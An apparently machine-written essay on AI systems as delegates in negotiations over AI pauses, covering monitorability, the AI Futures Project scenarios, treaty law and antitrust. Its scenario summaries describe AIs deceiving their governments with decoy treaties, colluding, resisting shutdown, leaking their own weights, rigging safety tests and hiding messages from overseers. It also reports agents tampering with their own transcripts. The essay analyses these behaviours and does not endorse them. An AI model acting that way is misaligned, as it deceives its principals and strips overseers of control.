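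A principal might try to catch collusion by reading the reasoning its delegate writes before acting. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. This doesn't show that Astra hides plans from its users, but if models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, finding no sign of collusion in it will be weaker evidence that a delegate was loyal.

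### Delegates built on the same model

Two delegates built on the same base model might cooperate more easily, because each could predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Tennenholtz's matching programs cooperate for a similar reason, although unlike language models, they can read each other's code. Delegates from different developers may also resemble each other somewhat, since they are trained on much of the same public text.

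Project Deal contains a small example of such kinship. One Claude agent tried to buy 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". But Opus sellers still got higher prices from the weaker Haiku model, averaging $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Because every agent was a Claude model, the experiment can't show whether agents from different companies would have cooperated less.

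Cooperation between similar delegates could serve both principals. In the earlier pause game, two delegates that trusted each other to pause would get both principals the better result, provided the delegates controlled what each side did. Similar delegates might also share an idea of a fair split, which would make them less likely to commit to incompatible demands before the talks. One side's leaders might complain that a tougher delegate could have got them more, but they would still do better than in a race.

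The same similarity could harm both principals. If two copies of a model misread an inspection clause in the same way, neither would correct the other. A planted instruction that worked on one would probably work on the other, and each side could rehearse against a copy of its opponent's delegate. If the shared model was misaligned, the two copies might also pursue the same goals, such as weaker monitoring of AI systems. Using different models would reduce these risks, and each principal could have an unrelated model look for clauses that benefit the delegates more than the people they represent.

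### Human envoys and AI delegates

Human envoys aren't perfectly loyal either. They may want a deal signed before they retire, or a job with a company the agreement affects. They can also disobey. In 1847 President James Polk recalled Nicholas Trist, his envoy to Mexico, but Trist stayed and signed a peace treaty in early 1848. Its terms broadly matched Polk's original instructions, although Polk had since begun to consider demanding more territory. Polk dismissed Trist but still sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it with changes.

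By Liu's standards, Trist acted on an outdated mandate, and a faithful delegate would have gone home. Yet he ended a war on terms his government accepted. A strict rule against exceeding a mandate would prevent cases like this as well as harmful ones. The rule is probably still right for AI delegates, because a president can judge the motives of a diplomat he has known for years but has no comparable basis for judging a model's.

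One large advantage of AI delegates over envoys is that their principals can test them in advance and record every message they send. A ministry could put its delegate through thousands of invented negotiations, or replay one with a single sentence changed, as Liu did. The advantage is smaller if a delegate behaves differently in tests or can alter the records. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had researched how to tamper with their own transcripts and had succeeded on a small scale. A ministry would therefore need to keep the logs on a system that the delegate can't reach.

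An AI delegate may also be less loyal to its side because the company that built it has a business to protect. A government that wanted to limit frontier training might well use a delegate from one of the companies it planned to limit. Even without sabotage, a slight tendency to favour weak inspections would be enough to help the company, and it would be difficult to find. This conflict would usually affect governments but not two developers negotiating with their own models.

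### Loyalty to a leader or to a country

It isn't obvious whom a state's loyal delegate should obey, because it represents the country but takes instructions from whoever holds office. A president might, for example, tell the delegate to accept weak inspections if the rival agrees to announce the deal just before an election. That would help the president's campaign but leave the country with a worse agreement. An AI delegate that follows its instructions perfectly would produce this result more reliably than a human delegate.

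Human diplomats provide some protection against such orders because they can argue, delay, resign or tell the legislature. An AI delegate trained never to reveal its principal's secrets might have none of these options. Leaders on both sides who used such delegates could bargain for their own benefit with few witnesses. *Freeing Thucydides* raised this danger for permanent settlements, but the same danger would apply to an ordinary five-year treaty.

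Developers could train delegates to refuse illegal instructions, which would stop a leader from taking a bribe through the treaty. This training wouldn't stop the president in the example, because leaders may lawfully make poor agreements at times that suit them. A delegate could go further and refuse anything it considered bad for the country, but it would then be overriding an elected government, and nobody has yet shown that its judgement is good enough to justify that. A more modest rule would have the delegate obey lawful instructions but keep a record of them that the leader can't erase, for those who later have to approve the treaty.

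The same difficulty arises inside a company. A chief executive might prefer terms that protect their own reputation or the company's share price, while the board would choose a longer pause. If the mandate names the company as the principal, it should also specify who may change the instructions during the talks, and whether the delegate must tell the board when someone does.

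## Published scenarios in which AIs make the deal

In two published scenarios about superhuman AI, an AI delegate tells its government only part of what it has agreed to. In a third, each government's AI delegate deceives it. All three scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group has also published a plan that it recommends, in which people make the deal.

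The scenarios work well as thought experiments because their writers had to decide who would propose each agreement, what each government would be told and why it would sign. They aren't evidence that any of this will happen, and they aren't meant as advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse many of the choices in either ending of *AI 2027*, and they write that even the happier one "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for". The scenarios also aren't independent of one another, since the 2026 scenario, by its author's own account, borrows its central device from *AI 2027*.

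### The race ending of AI 2027

Both endings branch from the same decision in late 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

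China's leader, rather than an AI, makes the first offer of a deal, with unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. China's leading developer is three months behind at the time. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he does not pause.

In 2028 the Chinese system also turns out to be misaligned. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give their AI more control. By 2029 the two countries are close to a war that neither AI wants to fight. To avoid it, the AIs propose a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will replace them both and want America and China to flourish.

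Both governments accept after long debates in which the same AIs advise them. The governments want to end the arms race, and the AIs have given them good advice for a year with no sign of treachery. International monitors confirm that each country replaces its chips. But Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

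The monitors in this story correctly verify that the old chips are gone, an outcome that also serves the AIs' goals, but nobody can check what Consensus-1 is for.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful for a decision this large, because lobbyists' opponents normally have their own advisers. The AIs' real advantage is that they are on the same side. If Washington wanted a second opinion on Consensus-1 from a system as capable as Agent-5, it would have to ask China's AI, which helped design Consensus-1.

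### The slowdown ending and its decoy treaty

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and build new systems whose written reasoning they can follow. These lead to Safer-4, which is superintelligent and aligned. The Chinese developer is under more pressure and picks an alignment method that merely seems likely to work. Its system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned.

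Human diplomacy fails in this ending as well. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify such a deal, but neither government fully believes them, and neither wants to be seen giving in. Two months later, an earlier version of Safer-4 sets out a compromise as one of several options, but the president decides to try to win outright.

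At a summit in June 2028, some American delegates get advice from Safer-4 through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The two systems are officially advisers, but in practice they steer the talks. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses, but it does run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has effectively been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests are run.

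In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to accumulate power and computing resources forever. Safer-4 wants a future in which Americans and their allies settle the universe. The two divide the property rights to space roughly according to their strength, so Safer-4 gets most of it. DeepCent-2 leaves Earth to Safer-4, and would let it replace China's government in exchange for a few percent more of space.

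Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 then write a decoy treaty for the public, which promises peace and gives both countries nearly everything they have asked for. A new AI, also called Consensus-1, will enforce the public treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

Both governments approve because the public wants a deal and the AIs argue convincingly that verification will work. American voters, who know no more than China's leaders do, elect the vice president a few months later, partly because of the treaty. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Many countries later join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under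 American control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether American officials could warn China that DeepCent-2 had betrayed it, by swearing to this while connected to an AI lie detector. They conclude that China wouldn't trust an American detector, and that DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. The White House also seems to have little reason to give the warning, since it gains from the betrayal.

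Safer-4 is a loyal delegate by most of today's standards for delegates, since it serves its principal and reports everything to it. That loyalty doesn't help China, and it makes the deception possible. A government that sends an AI to negotiate would therefore need to know that its own delegate is loyal, and evidence that its rival's delegate is loyal to the rival would not reassure it.

### Three AIs divide space

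AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of the assumptions in *AI 2027*. Several American companies are nearly level, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the copy forms an alliance with China's main system, which becomes Deep-2. After the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, Agent-4 publishes its weights so that any government with enough computing power can run it. More than a dozen countries begin to use it, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, largely because they fear American domination. The United States relies on an aligned system called Elara-3.

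In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to ignore the warning. The AI Elara-3 persuades it to negotiate, because two other AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation the way human leaders would.

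In one published scenario, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 also agree to leave Earth alone.

These terms look very poor for the stronger side. In the earlier model of a race, a side with a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100 would accept 25 only if it expected to lose at least 65 by fighting. The AI Futures Project explains the terms by saying that Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring and, like the people it represents, is averse to risk. The split also makes more sense if people care mainly about Earth, because they would then be trading something they value little for something they value a lot. Even so, Agent-4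 and Deep-2 obtain three quarters of space by stockpiling weapons and being willing to use them. The White House also cannot easily tell whether Elara-3 is advising it to accept in good faith or has secretly joined the other two.

Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and officials decide the deal is the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about an arms control treaty. The author gives three reasons why those leaders accept it: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the systems advising them, and their main alternative is war.

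Another Consensus-1 is supposed to enforce both deals, but factories need nearly a year to make enough chips for it. Until then, the signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model. Only 13% of that computing power had been serving customers, which limits the damage. The economy still falls into disarray and some people want to abandon the treaty, but every country's AI advises it to stay. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. In later decades, China's government and other authoritarian governments fall, and humanity settles its quarter of space.

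The countries that host Agent-4 have little reason to sign the treaty. They adopted Agent-4 to catch up with the United States, and a country that stayed out could gain a lot by continuing to run it while the great powers' data centres were shut down. But in the scenario, these countries had wanted American progress to stop, and the treaty needs signatures only from the few with enough computing power to disrupt the pause. Signing also serves the goals of Agent-4, which advises them. These reasons help explain why they might be persuaded to sign, but not what they would gain, especially since the authoritarian governments among them later lose power.

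In a commentary on the scenario, Kokotajlo writes that events move a bit too fast and end a bit too well for his taste, although similar things often happen in his group's exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. The scenario's author says that the treaty could also have collapsed, and that he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. Its survival in the scenario is therefore not evidence of how likely such a treaty would be to survive.

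### Plan A, in which people negotiate

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents "Plan A" as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal at the most basic level.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who speaks only for himself, describes a scenario in which an American president proposes joint regulation of AI and China agrees. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, but that other countries behave as they naturally would, which includes cheating when that benefits them. It gives two reasons to expect China to agree: China also fears losing control of events, and it is behind, so a guaranteed tie would be an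 improvement.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that the other side can inspect. The group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, which is more optimistic than the earlier estimate that about 5% would be unaccounted for.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describe a cautious decade in which the whole process stays reversible. In Astral Codex Ten's account, this seems to depend on two limits. The first is a ceiling on AI capabilities, which both countries raise at the same pace and then hold at the level of the most brilliant humans in the mid-2030s. The second is physical containment in guarded data centres, whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries also monitor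 what the contained systems do. If something went wrong, people could presumably still lower the ceiling or switch the machines off.

The plan also has to limit shifts in power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years. By Powell's reasoning, China might prefer to break the agreement early. The two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both can monitor.

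In Plan A, AI systems do not take part in the first negotiation. For most of the plan they forecast the effects of policies, monitor one another and do alignment research. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, a step that would be hard to reverse. Elected and other human leaders continue to set policy. Astral Codex Ten also expects AI systems with different values to settle their conflicts through bargaining that people could not follow. Plan A therefore probably ends with AI brokers too, but people first have about ten years to find out whether they should trust them.

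The plan can't take much longer than that. The group estimates that a secret project with the untracked 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but better algorithms would meanwhile make dangerous systems easier to train on small computers. Arms control agreements also tend to weaken over time. Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, over Ukraine in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

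### Objections to Plan A

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even if both sides can check a deal, neither may be able to sign or keep it, because verification can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Friedman also disputes that the plan removes the need for trust, because each side would still rely on the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to trust that the other wasn't using inspections to spy.

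Much of the equipment is also missing. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology could be ready in one to two years. Both could be right if governments started funding the work now, but Friedman again doubts that they have the political will.

A reader who commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* objected that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also argued that a government frightened enough to sign Plan A might take over its AI companies, whereas the plan leaves them in private hands. Trump and Xi did discuss AI at the September summit, which weakens the first objection a little.

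It is also unclear whether the terms are good for both sides. The group puts a secret project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. In its list of open questions, *additional research for plan a*, the group says that it remains substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions about them.

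The reader's objection is strongest if American leaders expect to win. In the earlier example, A could expect 75 from racing if its chance of winning was 0.9, so a tie worth 50 to each side would be a bad deal. A would accept the tie only if it expected to lose at least 40 by racing, instead of 15. The president in the race ending of *AI 2027* refuses a Chinese offer for much the same reason.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the surplus is large enough for everyone. On this view, even the slow path brings very fast growth and a cure for cancer by 2035, while a race may end in extinction. Leaders who believe this should accept the tie, but those who don't will see it as giving up a lead for nothing. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI progress have already dismissed the fear behind the plan.

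Other countries join only as observers without a real vote, in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten considers even this unnecessary, because no other country could do much with AI. The group's 2026 scenario is a reason to doubt that, since it gives a dozen such countries enough influence to bring the world close to war.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

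| Scenario | Who proposes the deal | What the AI systems want | What governments know | Why they approve | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Both countries' AIs | To pursue their own goals without fighting each other | Neither knows whom the new AI serves | They fear war and trust their AI advisers | The new AI kills almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | China's AI | China's wants resources in space; America's serves its overseers | The White House knows everything, China only the decoy | The verification looks sound and the public wants peace | China's government falls and the US dominates |
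| 2026 scenario | Two misaligned AIs | They want space; America's AI protects its side | Only the White House knows the full terms | The main alternative is war | Most AI computing stops for months; humanity gets a quarter of space |
| Plan A | The American president | They take no part in the talks | Both know the terms, but not where every chip is | Both fear losing control, and China is behind | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

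Alignment makes the largest difference to how these scenarios end. In the race ending, neither government has an aligned system and almost everyone dies. In the next two, only the United States has one, and it survives while China loses its government. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the technical assumptions of the slowdown ending as optimistic, and the 2026 scenario comes from a writer who says he is more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the group. None of the three covers the case in which both governments' AIs are loyal and bargain honestly, which rivals would most want to know about.

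The faster a deal is made, the less human leaders can check it. In the three stories with AI negotiators, leaders approve the deal within weeks or months, which leaves no time to build an adviser independent of the systems proposing it. The agreement is also harder to carry out when chips are replaced slowly. Replacement takes several months in the slowdown ending and nearly a year in the 2026 scenario, where the extra delay is why most AI computing has to stop. At the pace of today's factories, the shutdown could last for years, and it is doubtful that any government would tolerate that.

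The terms of the deal depend on each side's willingness to fight as well as its power. The stronger side gets most of space in the slowdown ending but only a quarter of it in the 2026 scenario, because its opponents there are more willing to fight. A government that sent a cautious, humane AI to bargain with a reckless one might do badly even if it had the stronger army.

How much the principals' approval means depends on what they know. China would not have signed the decoy treaty if it had known about the division of space. The White House is better informed, but only because Safer-4 chooses to report honestly. Governments could try to prevent secret deals by letting their AIs talk only on a recorded channel that people can read. This might not have helped in the slowdown ending, where Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that DeepCent-2 could have hidden its offer in hints scattered through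 its public writing. Safer-4 would have understood the hints, and the Americans would have had to rely on Safer-4 to tell them what they meant.

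## Who must consent, in law and in domestic politics

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's government signs a treaty after its own AI has hidden half of the bargain from it. International law has rules about consent given without authority or because of a lie, but their drafters had human envoys in mind. Most of these rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which also contains the rules of interpretation that a treaty-following agent would apply. China is a party, and the United States treats much of the convention as customary law.

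### How a state binds itself

Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can carry out every step of making a treaty without presenting proof of authority. Anyone else who wants to bind the state normally needs full powers, a document in which the competent authority names the person who may represent the state.

Articles 11 to 15 list the ways a state can consent: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession. Signature alone is enough if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agreed that it would be. Article 11 also allows "any other means if so agreed".

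Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it won't join. If two governments signed a cap on training runs and one rushed through a run ten times the cap before its legislature voted, it would probably breach this duty. Two governments in a hurry could also apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it.

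### Whether an AI could hold full powers

The Vienna Convention defines full powers as a document that designates "a person or persons", and refers to the holder as "he". Nobody in 1969 meant this to include software, so on an ordinary reading an AI can't hold full powers. But two governments could probably get the same result through Article 11, by agreeing in advance that a treaty binds them once their AI delegates both transmit the same text. The consent would come from the earlier agreement, which people would have signed.

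It isn't clear what a government would gain by authorizing an AI to represent it. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can confirm an act by someone who had no authority to represent it, so a foreign minister could presumably adopt an AI's text with one signature. Reading the text would take much longer, but the law doesn't require the minister to do so.

Legal scholars have left much of this open. *Treaty-Following AI* largely sets aside the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties. It also argues that making AI agents legal persons would be unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. No international court appears to have ruled on whether an AI can represent a state.

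### A delegate that exceeds its authority

In Liu's tests, nearly half of the agreements that AI delegates reached involved some breach of their instructions. Article 47 makes it difficult for a government to escape such a deal. If a representative ignores a specific limit on their authority to consent, the state is still bound unless it told the other side about the limit beforehand.

A government would weaken its bargaining position by announcing a numerical limit. It would do better to announce a restriction that reveals no number, such as a rule that nothing its AI accepts is final until a minister has signed.

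A state can rarely escape a treaty by showing that it consented in breach of its own constitution. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows that excuse only if the breach was obvious to any state acting in good faith and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

### When one side's AI lies

Suppose state A's AI delegate tells state B that A has 2 million AI chips when A actually has 3 million. A's government doesn't know about the lie. B signs a pause that it would have refused if it had known the true number.

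Article 49 lets a state contest its consent if the "fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State" led it to sign, so B would have to show that the lie was A's conduct. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state should answer for the agents it deploys, but this depends on an "evolutive" reading of the United Nations' articles on state responsibility, which lets their meaning develop over time. A tribunal might also hesitate to use those articles to decide whether a treaty is valid, because they deal with responsibility for wrongful acts. B probably still has the better argument, because A chose the delegate, authorised it to speak and would benefit from the lie. A government whose ambassador had lied could hardly avoid responsibility by saying it did not know about the lie.

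B might also have to prove intent to deceive. Language models sometimes make up numbers, and an invented figure looks more like a mistake than fraud. The best evidence would be in the delegate's logs, which A controls.

Error, under Article 48, may be easier to claim because no one has to be at fault. B would need to show that it had assumed a certain fact and that this assumption was an essential basis of its consent. But B loses the claim if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. A government that accepted an AI's unverified count of chips might lose for that reason.

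The choice between the two claims affects the remedy. If a treaty is invalid, each side can ask the other to restore the earlier position as far as possible, but a state responsible for fraud loses that right. No tribunal can restore it once the two sides have shown each other their training methods.

Articles 50 and 51 cover the corruption and coercion of a representative. In *AI 2027*, China's DeepCent-2 betrays its government in exchange for a share of space, and the White House knows about it. If a human envoy had done this, China would have a strong claim of corruption under Article 50. But DeepCent-2 was officially an adviser and human leaders approved the treaty, so it may not count as a "representative". Coercion under Article 51 means acts or threats directed against the representative. A planted instruction that takes control of a delegate has a similar effect, but fraud seems a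 closer fit.

A state with a good claim for annulling a treaty must still give the other parties at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. A hidden training run might take only a few weeks, so it could finish before then. B could also lose its claim if it learned the truth and kept acting as if the treaty were valid.

### Ratification in Washington and Beijing

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it, which is 67 if all 100 vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans after the midterm elections. Trump would therefore need 23 Democrats even if every Republican supported him, and 34 senators from any party could block the treaty.

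American presidents make most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Congress approves some of these executive agreements by a simple majority in both houses, as it did in 1972 with Richard Nixon's temporary limit on nuclear missile launchers. Others carry out an earlier treaty or rest on the president's own powers.

The law is unsettled on how far a president could commit the United States to limits on AI without Congress. A federal statute requires a treaty or new legislation for any commitment that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and lawyers could dispute whether a commercial training run is an armament. The president would probably also need a new law to order private companies to obey a cap. An incident channel needs much less approval, since it mainly commits officials to answer messages.

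In China, the State Council (the central government) concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. In practice, the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand. An American negotiator therefore has to satisfy far fewer people in Beijing than a Chinese negotiator does in Washington.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

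The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to win approval at home. Putnam called the agreements that could win that approval a side's "win-set". A deal can succeed only if the two win-sets overlap.

In the race between A and B, the negotiators could agree on any share for A from 45 to 75. Suppose A's legislature demands at least 65 and B's leadership will concede at most 60. A's win-set is then 65 to 75 and B's is 45 to 60, so there is no division both sides would approve. If the negotiators sign an agreement at 60, A's legislature will reject it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because A fails to deliver even though its negotiators meant to keep their word.

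An AI adviser that modelled both domestic audiences could warn the negotiators before they signed a deal that either audience would reject. It could also look for something to add to the deal. A's legislature wants at least 65 and B's leadership wants at least 40, which adds up to 105 when the prize is worth only 100. Suppose B admits inspectors to more sites, which A's legislators value at 6 and B's leaders count as a loss of 2. A lifts some tariffs, which B's leaders value at 6 and A's legislators count as a loss of 2. Each concession adds a net 4, so the whole package is worth 108. If A gets 62 of the prize and B gets 38, A's legislators value the package at 66 and B's leaders value it at 42, so both approve.

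Putnam's main example was a package of this kind, agreed at a summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy their government promised, and they used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home.

The adviser could also expose a common bluff, in which A's negotiator seeks a better deal by claiming that the legislature would reject anything below 70. An AI could check this claim against legislators' votes and speeches. China's leaders reveal much less about their disagreements, so the AI would probably catch American bluffs more often than Chinese ones.

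But the adviser can't vote, and even if it is right about each side 90% of the time and its errors are independent, 19% of the deals it expects to pass will fail. Opinions can also change between signature and ratification, as the Senate's membership did in November. And if A's legislators won't accept a smaller share whatever they are offered in return, no package will win their consent. A's president might bypass them with an executive agreement and accept any share from 45 to 60, but the legislators could then refuse to pay for the inspectors.

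### Who can bind a company

A chief executive can usually sign routine contracts, but a promise to hold back the company's main product for months would normally go to the board. A rival may still be able to enforce a deal the board never approved. Under American law, if a company leads others to believe its negotiator has authority to sign, it generally can't escape the deal later by citing limits on that authority it had kept secret.

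Contract law is more open to AI delegates than treaty law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, allows software agents to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A company could therefore be bound by an agreement to pause that none of its directors had seen.

The directors would also have to defend the deal to shareholders, who could accuse them of giving away a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more room to weigh safety against profit.

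### Why an agreement to slow down is hazardous

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal per se, meaning regardless of its benefits. Courts judge many other collaborations by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow down could be treated as illegal per se. A joint safety research project in which each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend.

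Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap work endangered the public. Executives who break Section 1 of the Sherman Act can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Some lawyers think the companies have a better case than this suggests. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have stressed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a result.

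Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they developed cleaner technology together and then agreed not to exceed the legal standard. An agreement among AI developers on a minimum amount of safety testing would be easier to defend because, unlike the carmakers' agreement, it would not limit how much they do for the public.

A court may soon test some of these arguments. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on the day Amodei published his essay, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they don't object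 to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules.

Under competition law, an informal understanding can count as an agreement even without a signed contract, so the developers could face legal risk from an agreement they can't enforce. The claim still looks weak if it rests mainly on public posts, since Altman's pledge covered only outside evaluators.

### When AI agents do the talking

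Companies can't avoid competition law by having AI agents negotiate for them. If two boards instruct their agents to agree to slow AI development, a court would probably treat the result as an agreement between the companies. The legal outcome is much less certain if the agents reach an understanding that neither company asked for.

The nearest cases concern software that sets prices. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in two American appeals courts, a claim could go ahead if the software pooled competitors' non-public information but failed if it used each client's data separately. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) adds that an appeals court revived another case over shared pricing software, partly because of allegations about non-public data. European enforcers can act against an exchange of information even without proving a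 formal agreement.

This is awkward for an AI mediator, which has to collect both companies' secrets to do its job. Sealed hardware could stop either company from seeing the other's plans, but the mediator would still have both and might propose a joint delay. These cases are about prices, and a court might treat safety differently, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

### Requests for an exemption

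American companies have had little official guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines. It asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter AI Central. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) warned that competition law might prevent the verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

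In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass one in Congress. By October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

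Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Smaller developers also objected. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division made a more limited offer, promising to meet with any developer that had a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department can also review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. A 2014 policy tells companies they can share technical information about cyberattacks, but as Mondaq points out, it doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing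 of releases.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about an antitrust exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed one but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. By early December neither Congress nor the agencies had announced an exemption.

Legislation could make agreement between companies unnecessary, because they would all have to obey the same law. On 30 November Amodei proposed rules that might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If Congress set that delay, rival developers would not need a broker to negotiate it.

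### Leaving an agreement

Before approving a treaty, a government will want to know how it could leave. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In those cases, a state must give twelve months' notice.

Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the article might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI. Negotiators are already discussing that danger, so it would be hard to claim later that nobody had foreseen it.

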